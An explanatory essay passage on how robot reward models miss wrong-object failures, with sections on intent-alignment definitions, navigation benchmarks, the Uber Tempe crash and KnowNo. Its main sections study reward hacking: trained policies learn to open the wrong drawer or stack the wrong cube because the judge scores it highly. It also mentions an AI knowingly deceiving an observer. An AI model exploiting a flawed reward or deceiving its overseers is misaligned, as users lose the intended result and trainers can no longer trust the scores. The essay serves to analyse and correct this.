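Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup but responded little to which drawer the instruction named. If it had simply mistaken the upper drawer for the middle one, asking for the top drawer should have reversed its ranking of the two, but it didn't. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness. Both resemble the coffee-making robot that never connected the word "red" to the image.

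The training examples may explain why. If a recording of a drawer was usually paired with an instruction from an unrelated task, a model could reject the pair from the task alone, without checking the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples where the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, similarly conclude that a model can reject a wrong object only if its training covered such failures or it connects the instruction to the objects in the scene.

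### When a failure becomes more common

It may seem odd that training increased a failure that scored slightly below success. The explanation comes from a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $\pi$ the new one and $r(\tau)$ the reward for an attempt $\tau$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

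The KL divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

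$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore gives each attempt its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by a factor that grows with the attempt's reward.

For weak optimisation, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If $p_0(c)$ is the share of attempts that had outcome *c* before training, the new share is approximately

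$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, even if another outcome scores higher.

We can see this with numbers close to those for the drawer. Suppose every attempt receives exactly the average score for its outcome:

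| Outcome | Score | Share before training | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 29% | 61% | 96% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 37% | 4% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 48% | 2% | 0% |

The average score before training is 0.32. Successes (0.64) and wrong-object failures (0.61) both score well above that, so training makes both more common and other failures rarer. Wrong-object failures decline only under very strong optimisation, when few other failures remain and the small gap between 0.64 and 0.61 starts to matter.

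Real scores vary within each outcome, so strong optimisation favours whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the network and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. With true task completion as the reward, the selector reached 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure. A trainer would notice the drop in successes with Robometer. Gentler training only slows the growth of wrong-object failures, and it makes the problem harder to notice.

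The formula predicted the main drawer result fairly well. Reweighting the starting policy's attempts to match the measured gain in reward predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula predicted the size of changes less accurately elsewhere. For one reward that combined Robometer with a separate classifier, it predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 15.5. Reweighting can only change how often the robot does things it already did, whereas training the whole network also produces new behaviour.

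### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

The rule uses only attempts from before training, so researchers can test it in advance. Luo and colleagues did this with a second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target, so the two outcomes competed directly.

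Position also influenced Robometer's average scores:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Stacking the cube in the second position instead of the first added at least .15 to the judge's score, while stacking the right cube instead of the near-red one added at most .06. When the target was in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, stacking the decoy scored .67 and stacking the target scored .55. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training on the judge's score would increase wrong-object stacks in this placement. It increased them from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them.

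With the two cubes swapped, the target was in the favoured position, and the rule predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks. They fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. In the last test, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, so the first position scored higher when averaged over both decoys. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

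These tests also show that applying the rule requires knowing which outcomes compete. With the cubes swapped, stacks of the near-red decoy averaged .52, well above the .34 average for all attempts. Someone who relied on that comparison, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase. The right comparison was with stacks of the target, which averaged .73.

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a trainer can run before training. The trainer runs the starting policy, labels the outcome of each attempt, scores the attempts with the reward model, and compares the wrong-object failures with the outcomes they could replace. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, while one training run needed 5,040. Its prediction was right in all nine studies where they applied it, including seven where they made the prediction before training. However, all nine used the same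 two tasks, and working out which outcomes compete might be harder in a less familiar task.

### Putting the other objects back

A wrong-object failure scores high because something moved in the way the instruction described. To remove this source of reward, Luo and colleagues changed the images before Robometer scored them. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene at each of the eight frames, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. If the arm had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images showed both drawers closed.

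This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from .61 to .19, and that of successes only from .64 to .61. Training on the new score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, the same training eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. Policies trained this way also did better on the physical arm, with wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

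In one control, rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. In another, withholding the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre reduced the robot's successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. Almost all the original successes had nudged another drawer, so under this rule successful attempts lost the reward too.

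The repair requires no outcome labels, but it does require identifying the object that the instruction names. The simulator does this, so Robometer no longer has to tell the drawers apart. In a real kitchen, a trainer would need another way to identify the mug and to produce an image with the bowl back in its place. The repair also doesn't discourage the robot from disturbing other objects. If the arm opens both drawers, the new images show only the middle one open, so the attempt can still earn a high score.

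### How reliable other judges are

Other tests from 2026 suggest that judges often make mistakes, but not always about which object the robot used. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 success detectors, models that decide whether a recorded attempt succeeded, on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing would give 0.50. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, below the 0.675 of the general-purpose model it is based on.

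In one of the sources, half of the failures involve the wrong object. RoboReward-8B scored 0.52 on this source, close to guessing, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and a specialised detector called Guardian scored 0.85. The source provides only the first and last frame of each attempt, which may have put RoboReward-8B at a disadvantage because its makers trained it on videos. Guardian's makers also created the source, so Guardian may not score as well on other recordings.

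Navasardyan and colleagues checked a sample of errors by hand and had the impression that detectors usually caught wrong-object failures and more often missed physical ones, such as a gripper closing on nothing. They present this as an informal reading, but it is consistent with the drawer results if detectors mainly confuse similar objects. A detector can probably tell a carrot from a spoon, but two drawers of the same cabinet differ mainly in position, and the near-red cube differed from the target only slightly in colour.

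Navasardyan and colleagues also found a bias towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous. In one case, the written reasoning of the model Gemma-4-31B left unresolved whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at its opening, but the verdict was still success.

Newer general-purpose models do not remove the problem. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared judges on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that the project's own judge had not trained on. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 73.9%, and Robometer reached 59.8%. The comparison is uneven because Robometer received the full video and the other two received only four frames. It also doesn't separate wrong-object failures from other failures, so it can't show whether a newer judge would have avoided the drawer problem.

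### Stricter thresholds

A trainer worried about false successes can accept only attempts that the judge scores very highly. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that rewarding failures harms learning more than overlooking successes does. It proposed giving a single reward when the match between an attempt and its instruction passes a high threshold, which the trainer sets using examples of real successes.

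*VLAW* (Guo, Lee et al., 2026) used a similar approach to choose training examples for a robot from computer-generated videos. When asked whether each of 40 attempts had succeeded, the judge accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the accepted attempts were failures. Accepting an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of failures it accepted.

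This works if the judge is less confident about failures than about successes, which was not true of Robometer and the upper drawer. Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts on a second drawer layout by Robometer's score:

| Attempts kept | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,992 | 6,340 | 3,636 | 11,016 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 156 | 0 |
| Top 64 | 23 | 41 | 0 |
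| Top 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 |

A strict threshold removes all the other failures, but the share of remaining attempts with the wrong drawer rises from 61% in the top 256 to 81% in the top 16. The starting policy for these attempts had already been trained against both reward models, which may have made high-scoring mistakes more common than usual. The result still shows that a trainer should find out which failures a threshold lets through before making it stricter.

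### What the trained robot is aiming at

After Robometer training, the simulated arm opened the middle drawer in about 27% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in about 25%. If we say that its goal was to open the requested drawer, the wrong-object failures were mistakes, but then it is hard to explain why more training produced more of them. If we say that its goal was to produce whatever the judge scores as an opened drawer, that describes both the successes and the failures. The stacking tests showed that this description also lets us predict the effects of training.

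That describes what training rewarded well, but it is less convincing as the robot's own goal. The policy uses images from two cameras, while Robometer uses images from a third. The policy never receives Robometer's score as an input; the score only determines how training adjusts the network. If an engineer replaced Robometer with a perfect judge after training, the robot would keep opening the upper drawer just as often. A robot with an image goal about the judge's camera would have some reason to find out what that camera showed, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the arm did.

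Describing the robot's goal as "the requested drawer" has a similar problem. The robot's network was built for a single task and works from its current observations, so only the reward model receives the words "open the middle drawer". At most, the robot could have the middle drawer as its goal, without representing that drawer as requested.

The robot also doesn't seem to be exploiting the judge knowingly, as an AI does when it serves an observer an apricot it knows is plastic. The starting policy already pulled the upper drawer in some attempts, and training made this more common because it scored well. A robot can therefore benefit from a judge's misperception without representing the judge at all. The same may be true of the 2017 hand, which could have learned a rewarded position without representing the raters' beliefs.

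Nor is the drawer case goal misgeneralization, because pulling the upper drawer already earned a high reward in the setting where the robot trained.

For the stacking robot, "take the cube in the second position" may be the best description, because the robot stacked the wrong object 69% of the time in one placement and never when the cubes were swapped. Someone who saw only the swapped placement, with its 88% success rate, would conclude that the robot was trying to stack the bright red cube. Luo and colleagues tested each trained policy only in the placement it had trained on, so their results can't rule out that explanation. An engineer could check by swapping the cubes after training and seeing whether the robot still stacks the red one.

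## Judging success by intention, by outcome or by function

If the stacking robot takes the wrong cube after the engineer swaps them, people could still disagree about how to judge its attempts before the swap. In 88% of those attempts, the requested cube ended up on the block. Alignment researchers often judge a system by what it is trying to do. Designers of robot benchmarks judge it by the outcome, and safety engineers judge it by whether it serves its purpose reliably enough for the risk involved.

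### Four attempts to fetch the mug

The kitchen robot can identify an object correctly or incorrectly, and the mug can end up in the sink or not. In all four of these cases, the robot is trying to put the requested mug in the sink:

| Identification | Result | What happens | Intention | Outcome | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | It recognises the mug and delivers it | pass | pass | pass |
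| right | wrong | It recognises the mug but drops it on the floor | pass | fail | check the gripper |
| wrong | wrong | It takes the bowl for the mug and delivers the bowl | pass | fail | check the vision system |
| wrong | right | It takes the bowl for the mug but delivers the mug | pass | pass | check the vision system and the positioning |

In the last case, the robot succeeds by luck. It reaches for the bowl, which it mistakes for the mug, but it misjudges the bowl's position by fifteen centimetres and its gripper closes on the mug. The two errors cancel out, and the owner gets what she asked for. If an engineer fixed only the positioning error, the robot would start delivering the bowl.

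The robot passes the intention test in every row because its aim never changes. The test therefore distinguishes it only from robots with different aims, such as one that recognises both objects and takes whichever is on the left.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property "intent alignment" on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still misunderstand an instruction, lack knowledge of the world or overlook a harmful side effect. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

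Christiano describes an AI that buys apples for someone because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. It is trying to do what she wants, but also trying to buy apples, which she doesn't want. Christiano counts it as aligned because it would buy whatever it thought she wanted. The kitchen robot differs only in being wrong about an object rather than a preference.

The best reason to judge by intention is that it helps predict what will happen as a system becomes more capable. Better vision would fix the kitchen robot's mistake, but it might only help an AI that knowingly serves plastic apricots to keep doing so. Rohin Shah similarly argued that a system trying to help will make mistakes, but that these seem much less likely to end in catastrophe. Wei Dai, who devised the grid robot, objected that some problems of competence are just as urgent, such as helping people understand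 their own values.

This standard seems too lenient when a robot's labels stay swapped. The robot could put a bowl in the sink every day for a year, leave the mug on the counter, and still count as aligned. It would fail the definition in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which requires an agent to achieve its user's intentions robustly.

Christiano also acknowledges that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system has very little ability, such as an assistant that can't recognise its operator. The same problem arises for a robot whose network never connected the word "mug" to anything in its images.

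### Which objective counts as the intention

Researchers later disagreed about where to look for the intention of a trained network. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post, starts from definitions by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger defines intent alignment using a system's *behavioural objective*, the objective its behaviour appears to optimise. The system is intent aligned if the best policy for that objective would do nothing people would judge to be bad.

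The post argues that Hubinger's definition blurs the difference between intention and impact, because the behavioural objective depends on what the system accomplishes. It proposes using the *mesa-objective* instead, an objective that the trained system itself represents and optimises.

The two definitions can give different results when an agent misidentifies objects. Suppose the kitchen robot always mistakes the bowl for the mug. Its behaviour fits the objective "bowl in the sink", but it plans with the objective "mug in the sink". If putting the bowl in the sink counts as bad, the robot is intent aligned under the post's proposal but not under Hubinger's definition.

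One commenter doubted that trained networks would contain such an explicit objective. They wanted a notion of intention that also covers messier mixtures of heuristics and competing goals, since otherwise people might not count as acting intentionally either. This broader notion would suit a robot model like π0.5, which partly searches for the named object and partly returns to the object's old location.

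Another commenter suggested identifying the mesa-objective from the agent's behaviour across every possible environment. The behavioural objective would be what the agent appears to pursue in the tested environments. The commenter cited a proof that an experimenter who could vary the environment freely could recover the agent's reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The proof covers only agents that always act optimally in a world with finitely many states and actions, so it does not cover a robot that misreads a clear image. Ward and colleagues' proof about their behavioural test does not cover such a robot either.

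The proof also requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, and the commenters disagreed about whether such a boundary is more than a useful fiction. The kitchen robot's apparent goal depends on where that boundary lies. If the agent is only the part that plans, the swapped labels come from its environment, and it acts optimally to get a mug into the sink. If the agent also includes the vision system, the same movements look like an effort to get a bowl into the sink.

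### How benchmarks score a search for an object

Benchmark designers avoid these questions by scoring the true state of a simulator. They have good reason not to rely on the agent's own judgment of success, which can be wrong if it misidentifies objects. *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments* (Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that records the objects it believes are present and declares success when that record satisfies its goal. To pick up an object, it sends the object's estimated coordinates to the simulator, which picks up whatever is there. The agent put one named object on another in 50% of 400 episodes with its own object detector, and in 80% when the simulator supplied the true objects.

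In *object-goal navigation*, an agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to find any object of a named type, such as a chair. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended scoring each attempt as simply a success or a failure. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, set out four conditions for success:

- The agent issues a STOP action, which indicates that it "believes" it has reached the object.
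- It is in a place where a robot of its size could stand.
- It is close to the object's surface, with one metre as a suggested starting limit.
- The object is in view, even if only one pixel of it shows. A looser version requires only that the agent could bring the object into view by turning or tilting its camera.

The STOP condition prevents an agent from succeeding just by passing a chair it never detected, and the visibility condition rules out success from the other side of a wall.

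Batra and colleagues call the STOP condition "intentionality", but a STOP does not show which object the agent took for the goal. Suppose an agent looking for a bed mistakes a bench for one and stops beside it. If a real bed is within a metre, the attempt can count as a success. *Stubborn* (2022) explains that under the rules of the Habitat Challenge, a navigation competition, the agent does not have to face the goal when it stops, so the bed could be behind it. Batra and colleagues wanted to measure whether an agent can get to an object, not whether it can detect one, so they may not mind such a lucky success, though it would be a problem for someone who wants the robot to change the sheets.

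Researchers often report a second score that also rewards short routes:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i, l_i)}$$

Here, $S_i$ is 1 if attempt *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path, and $l_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the nearest suitable object. An agent that succeeds after walking 20 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 0.5. Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that walks 30 metres and stops just outside the limit scores 0, the same as one that never moves.

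### Finding the goal and walking past it

In *STOPWATCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) investigated why such agents fail. They trained a vision-language model to imitate a program that searches simulated homes, then tested it on 3,000 searches for types of object that had never been goals in training. The model came within 25 centimetres of a place with a clear view of the goal in 76% of searches but succeeded in only 52%. It often walked past the object. Each demonstration contained only one STOP action, at the end, so the model had few examples of when to stop.

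Liu and colleagues then trained the same model again with extra text before each action. The text, taken from the simulator's annotations, listed the objects in view and gave the distance to the goal. Success rose to 89%, and the model never stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining failures, it ran out of time while searching.

Real homes have no such annotations, so the full system, StopWatch, uses one network to predict the text from images and another to choose movements from the text and images. On a corrected version of the benchmark, it succeeded in 69.6% of searches, compared with 60.8% for LightNav-0, the best existing system tested. Separating the two networks was important, since a single network that wrote the text and then acted on it succeeded in 50.7% of searches, compared with 63.6% for a network that used no text.

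The separation also let Liu and colleagues correct what StopWatch perceived without changing how it acted. When they replaced the predicted distance with the true one wherever the system had correctly reported the goal, success rose from 69.6% to 78.6%. When they also corrected the list of objects, it rose to 91.6%. The network that chose the movements stayed the same, so mistaken perception must explain most of the failures. Unlike the robot arms that return to an object's old location, this system usually goes to the requested object once it has the right information.

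To find out which errors mattered, they checked what the perception network had reported when each of the 703 failed searches was decided:

| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It reported a goal that was not in view, and the agent stopped | 241 | 34% |
| It saw the goal but reported it as too close, and the agent stopped early | 183 | 26% |
| It missed a visible goal after the agent had reached it | 62 | 9% |
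| Its reports were correct, but the agent still failed | 90 | 13% |
| The agent never reached the goal and ran out of time | 94 | 13% |
| Other | 33 | 5% |

Reporting a goal that isn't there or missing a visible one accounts for 43% of the failures, and reporting a wrong distance accounts for 26%. Judged by intention, an agent that stops at something it takes for the goal has made an innocent mistake. That excuse doesn't apply when the agent stopped far from the goal although its perception network had correctly reported no goal in view, as happened in some of the 90 failures with correct reports.

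Other models show a similar pattern. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) gave 22 vision-language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations that agents face, such as controlling a robot or using a website. The best model answered 58.5% correctly. Most errors came from misreading the scene or losing track of how it had changed, and few came from misunderstanding the task. The models only answered questions, so the results don't show what they would have pursued when controlling a robot.

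### What a success rate hides

The best argument for judging by outcome is that people can do it without agreeing on what happens inside the network. But a single success rate combines different kinds of failure, and it depends on how the benchmark's designers define success and label the objects.

Liu and colleagues corrected a benchmark in which, under the official rules, an agent looking for a couch fails if it stops at one that the annotators called a "sofa". They merged 2,408 such labels into 540 types of object. They also removed 23% of the searches for new types of object, because the annotators had missed a goal object or given its name to something else. The program that produced the demonstrations succeeded in 72% of searches under the official rules and 96% under the corrected ones. The official score therefore measured agreement with the annotators' labels as well as success at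 finding objects.

The corrected rules are also stricter in requiring the agent to stop within 25 centimetres of a point from which the goal fills more than 5% of the image. On a benchmark with six types of object, the success rate of a system called Uni-NaVid fell from 62.5% under the official rules to 49.0% under the corrected ones.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) loosened a similar rule by allowing agents to stop within one metre of a marked viewing point, instead of the 10 centimetres required by the original evaluator. It also reported a separate score that credits stops farther away if the goal appeared in any of the agent's last three images. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the images from 953 stops. It found the goal in 699, found no goal in 129 and was unsure about 125. An agent can find an object without approaching it, which would be enough for someone who only wants to know where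 her keys are. No person independently checked these judgements, so the model may have misidentified the goal in some of the 699 stops.

Lucky successes are harder to find because researchers usually investigate failures. Liu and colleagues analysed only the failed searches, so StopWatch's 69.6% success rate could include searches in which the agent stopped for the wrong object close to the right one. They could check this with the same records by comparing the perception network's output at each successful stop with what was in view.

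### Misclassification without a malfunction

The main advantage of judging by function is that it identifies lucky successes. A safety engineer would want to know about these even if every search had ended well, because they are a sign of future failures.

For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization has a standard on this kind of problem, ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that "functional insufficiencies" cause. There are two kinds:

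- An *insufficiency of specification* means that the designers' description of what the vehicle or one of its parts should do is inadequate. They might, for example, have left out a situation that the vehicle will meet.
- A *performance insufficiency* means that a part can't do its job well enough, for example because a classifier confuses two types of object in poor light.

Both kinds can occur without anything breaking. ISO leaves faults such as a failed camera to a separate series of standards, ISO 26262, but includes misuse that makers could reasonably foresee. By the same distinction, a cracked lens in the kitchen example is a fault, while a classifier that mistakes the bowl for the mug when the camera is working has a performance insufficiency.

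That still leaves open how good the classifier has to be. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses human performance as the standard for machine vision. The Inverness camera would fail this standard, since viewers could tell the linesman's head from the ball. The kitchen robot might meet it if its only image hid the mug's handle and a person couldn't tell the mug from the bowl in it either. The comparison is less useful for machines with lidar or radar, which can detect things that people can't see.

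ISO 21448 applies to risk, so it doesn't treat every misclassification as a failure. A robot that mistakenly puts a bowl in the sink harms nobody, but if it confused two bottles of pills equally often, the risk could be unreasonable. Safety alone is an incomplete measure of success, because a robot could bring its owner the wrong dish every day without creating any hazard.

### The crash in Tempe

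On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had registered. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

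| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
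| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and directly in its way |

The car detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. The software predicted where an object would go from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated one person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the road.

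The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking as hard as the software allowed. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Under ISO 21448, its unstable labels were a performance insufficiency. Its specification was also insufficient, because the designers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The first version of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), appeared almost ten months after the crash, but the situation was foreseeable at the time. Uber trained its operators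 to watch for people crossing this way, and the NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risk.

A requirement based on human vision would have covered only part of the problem. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so the car did worse than a person could have. But its sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. The car still needed a correct label for her or, failing that, a prediction of her path that used her earlier positions.

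Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Keeping the earlier positions could help even when the label is wrong, because a car that took her for a bicycle could still predict that the bicycle was crossing the road. If that car then braked in time, it would get the right result despite a wrong identification, as the robot that grabbed the mug by accident did, but because of its design rather than luck.

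### Fault, performance and acceptable risk

Judging by outcome measures how often a system works. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If only one of those trips had failed, a benchmark that scored each trip as a success or a failure would have given them a success rate of 99.998%. That figure might help someone compare two fleets, but it would not show what the software did when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

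Intention matters most for fault. If the car had recognised a pedestrian and driven on because its goal was to finish quickly, the fault would lie in that goal. Nothing in the NTSB's record suggests that this happened. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the car did not intend to hit Herzberg, but that does not clear the people responsible for it. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. According to Streetsblog (2019), prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family.

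Judging by function determines which risks are acceptable, but the result depends on who specifies the function. The car held back its brakes exactly as Uber had designed it to, so someone judging it by the company's specification would conclude that this part worked. ISO 21448 avoids that conclusion by counting a bad specification as an insufficiency. Someone must then decide which risks are reasonable, because that can't be determined from the specification alone.

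Uber's design held back the brakes because braking hard for a false alarm can also cause a crash, and the company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber stopped holding back the brakes and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result does not show that the change would have been as harmless at the 45 mph the company had allowed in Tempe.

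## Acting when the object may be misidentified

Uber's designers had to weigh the risk of braking for nothing against the risk of hitting someone. A kitchen robot that isn't sure which object is the mug has an easier option, because it can stop and ask its owner. Whether it should ask depends on how sure it is, how bad a mistake would be and how much its questions annoy the owner.

Asking the owner only makes sense if the robot has a world goal, such as delivering the actual mug. The robot can then be unsure whether it is about to succeed, so it has a reason to find out. If its goal were to deliver whatever object it represents as the mug, delivering that object would always meet the goal, and the owner's answer could never improve the result.

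### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that moving the right object is worth 1 point, moving the wrong one costs 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. A question costs 0.1 and settles the matter, after which the robot moves the right object. If the robot gives probability *p* to having the right object, then

$$\text{acting} = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10, \qquad \text{asking} = 1 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

| Confidence | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
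|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.2 | 0.9 | ask |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.9 | ask |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.9 | ask |
| 99.5% | 0.945 | 0.9 | act |

Acting is better than doing nothing when the robot's confidence that it has identified the object correctly is above about 91% (10/11), but it is better than asking only above about 99% (10.9/11). At 95%, the robot should ask its owner if it can reach them and act if it can't.

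The threshold changes with the stakes. If a mistake costs *L* and a question costs *c*, acting without asking saves *c* but carries a probability of 1 − *p* of losing the point and paying the penalty. The robot should therefore act only if

$$1 - p < \frac{c}{1+L}$$

If the robot loses only 1 point for putting a bowl in the sink, the threshold falls to 95%. If it is choosing between two bottles of pills and loses 1,000 points for a mistake, the threshold rises to 99.99%. The threshold also depends on how often the owner makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer once in a hundred times, then with the original point values, asking is worth 0.79 and the threshold falls to about 98%.

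All of this assumes that *p* is accurate, meaning that when the robot is 99% confident, it is right 99% of the time. Neural networks' confidence scores often don't meet that standard.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a rule with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In their system, KnowNo, a language model receives a written description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the language model scores all five. The method then works as follows:

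1. People collect a *calibration set* of example cases and mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases.
2. The system looks up the score that the model gave to the right option in each case.
3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate *ε*, and the system sets a cutoff that the right option reached in enough of the calibration cases.
4. In a new case, the system keeps every option that scores at least the cutoff. These options form the *prediction set*.
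5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

More precisely, let $\hat f(x)_y$ be the model's score for option *y* in case *x*, and let $\kappa_i$ be 1 minus the score of the right option in calibration case *i*. With *N* calibration cases, $\hat q$ is the value in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ when the $\kappa_i$ are sorted from smallest to largest. The prediction set is

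$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. The model gave the correct options scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. The formula sets the cutoff at the eighth-highest score, 0.30. If the model now scores "move the left object" at 0.62 and "move the right object" at 0.35, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks the user which object to move. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.12, only the first is above the cutoff, so the robot moves the left object.

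The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the other nine. The score of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cutoff only in ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 2 in 10, so the prediction set contains the right option at least 80% of the time.

This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. A worse model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. In one test, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it chose a correct plan in 87% of cases with both.

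The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If the calibration set has no kitchen with a red bowl, the guarantee does not extend to homes where red bowls are common. Tasks with several steps raise a related problem, because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence of steps as one case and gives it the score of its lowest-scoring step.

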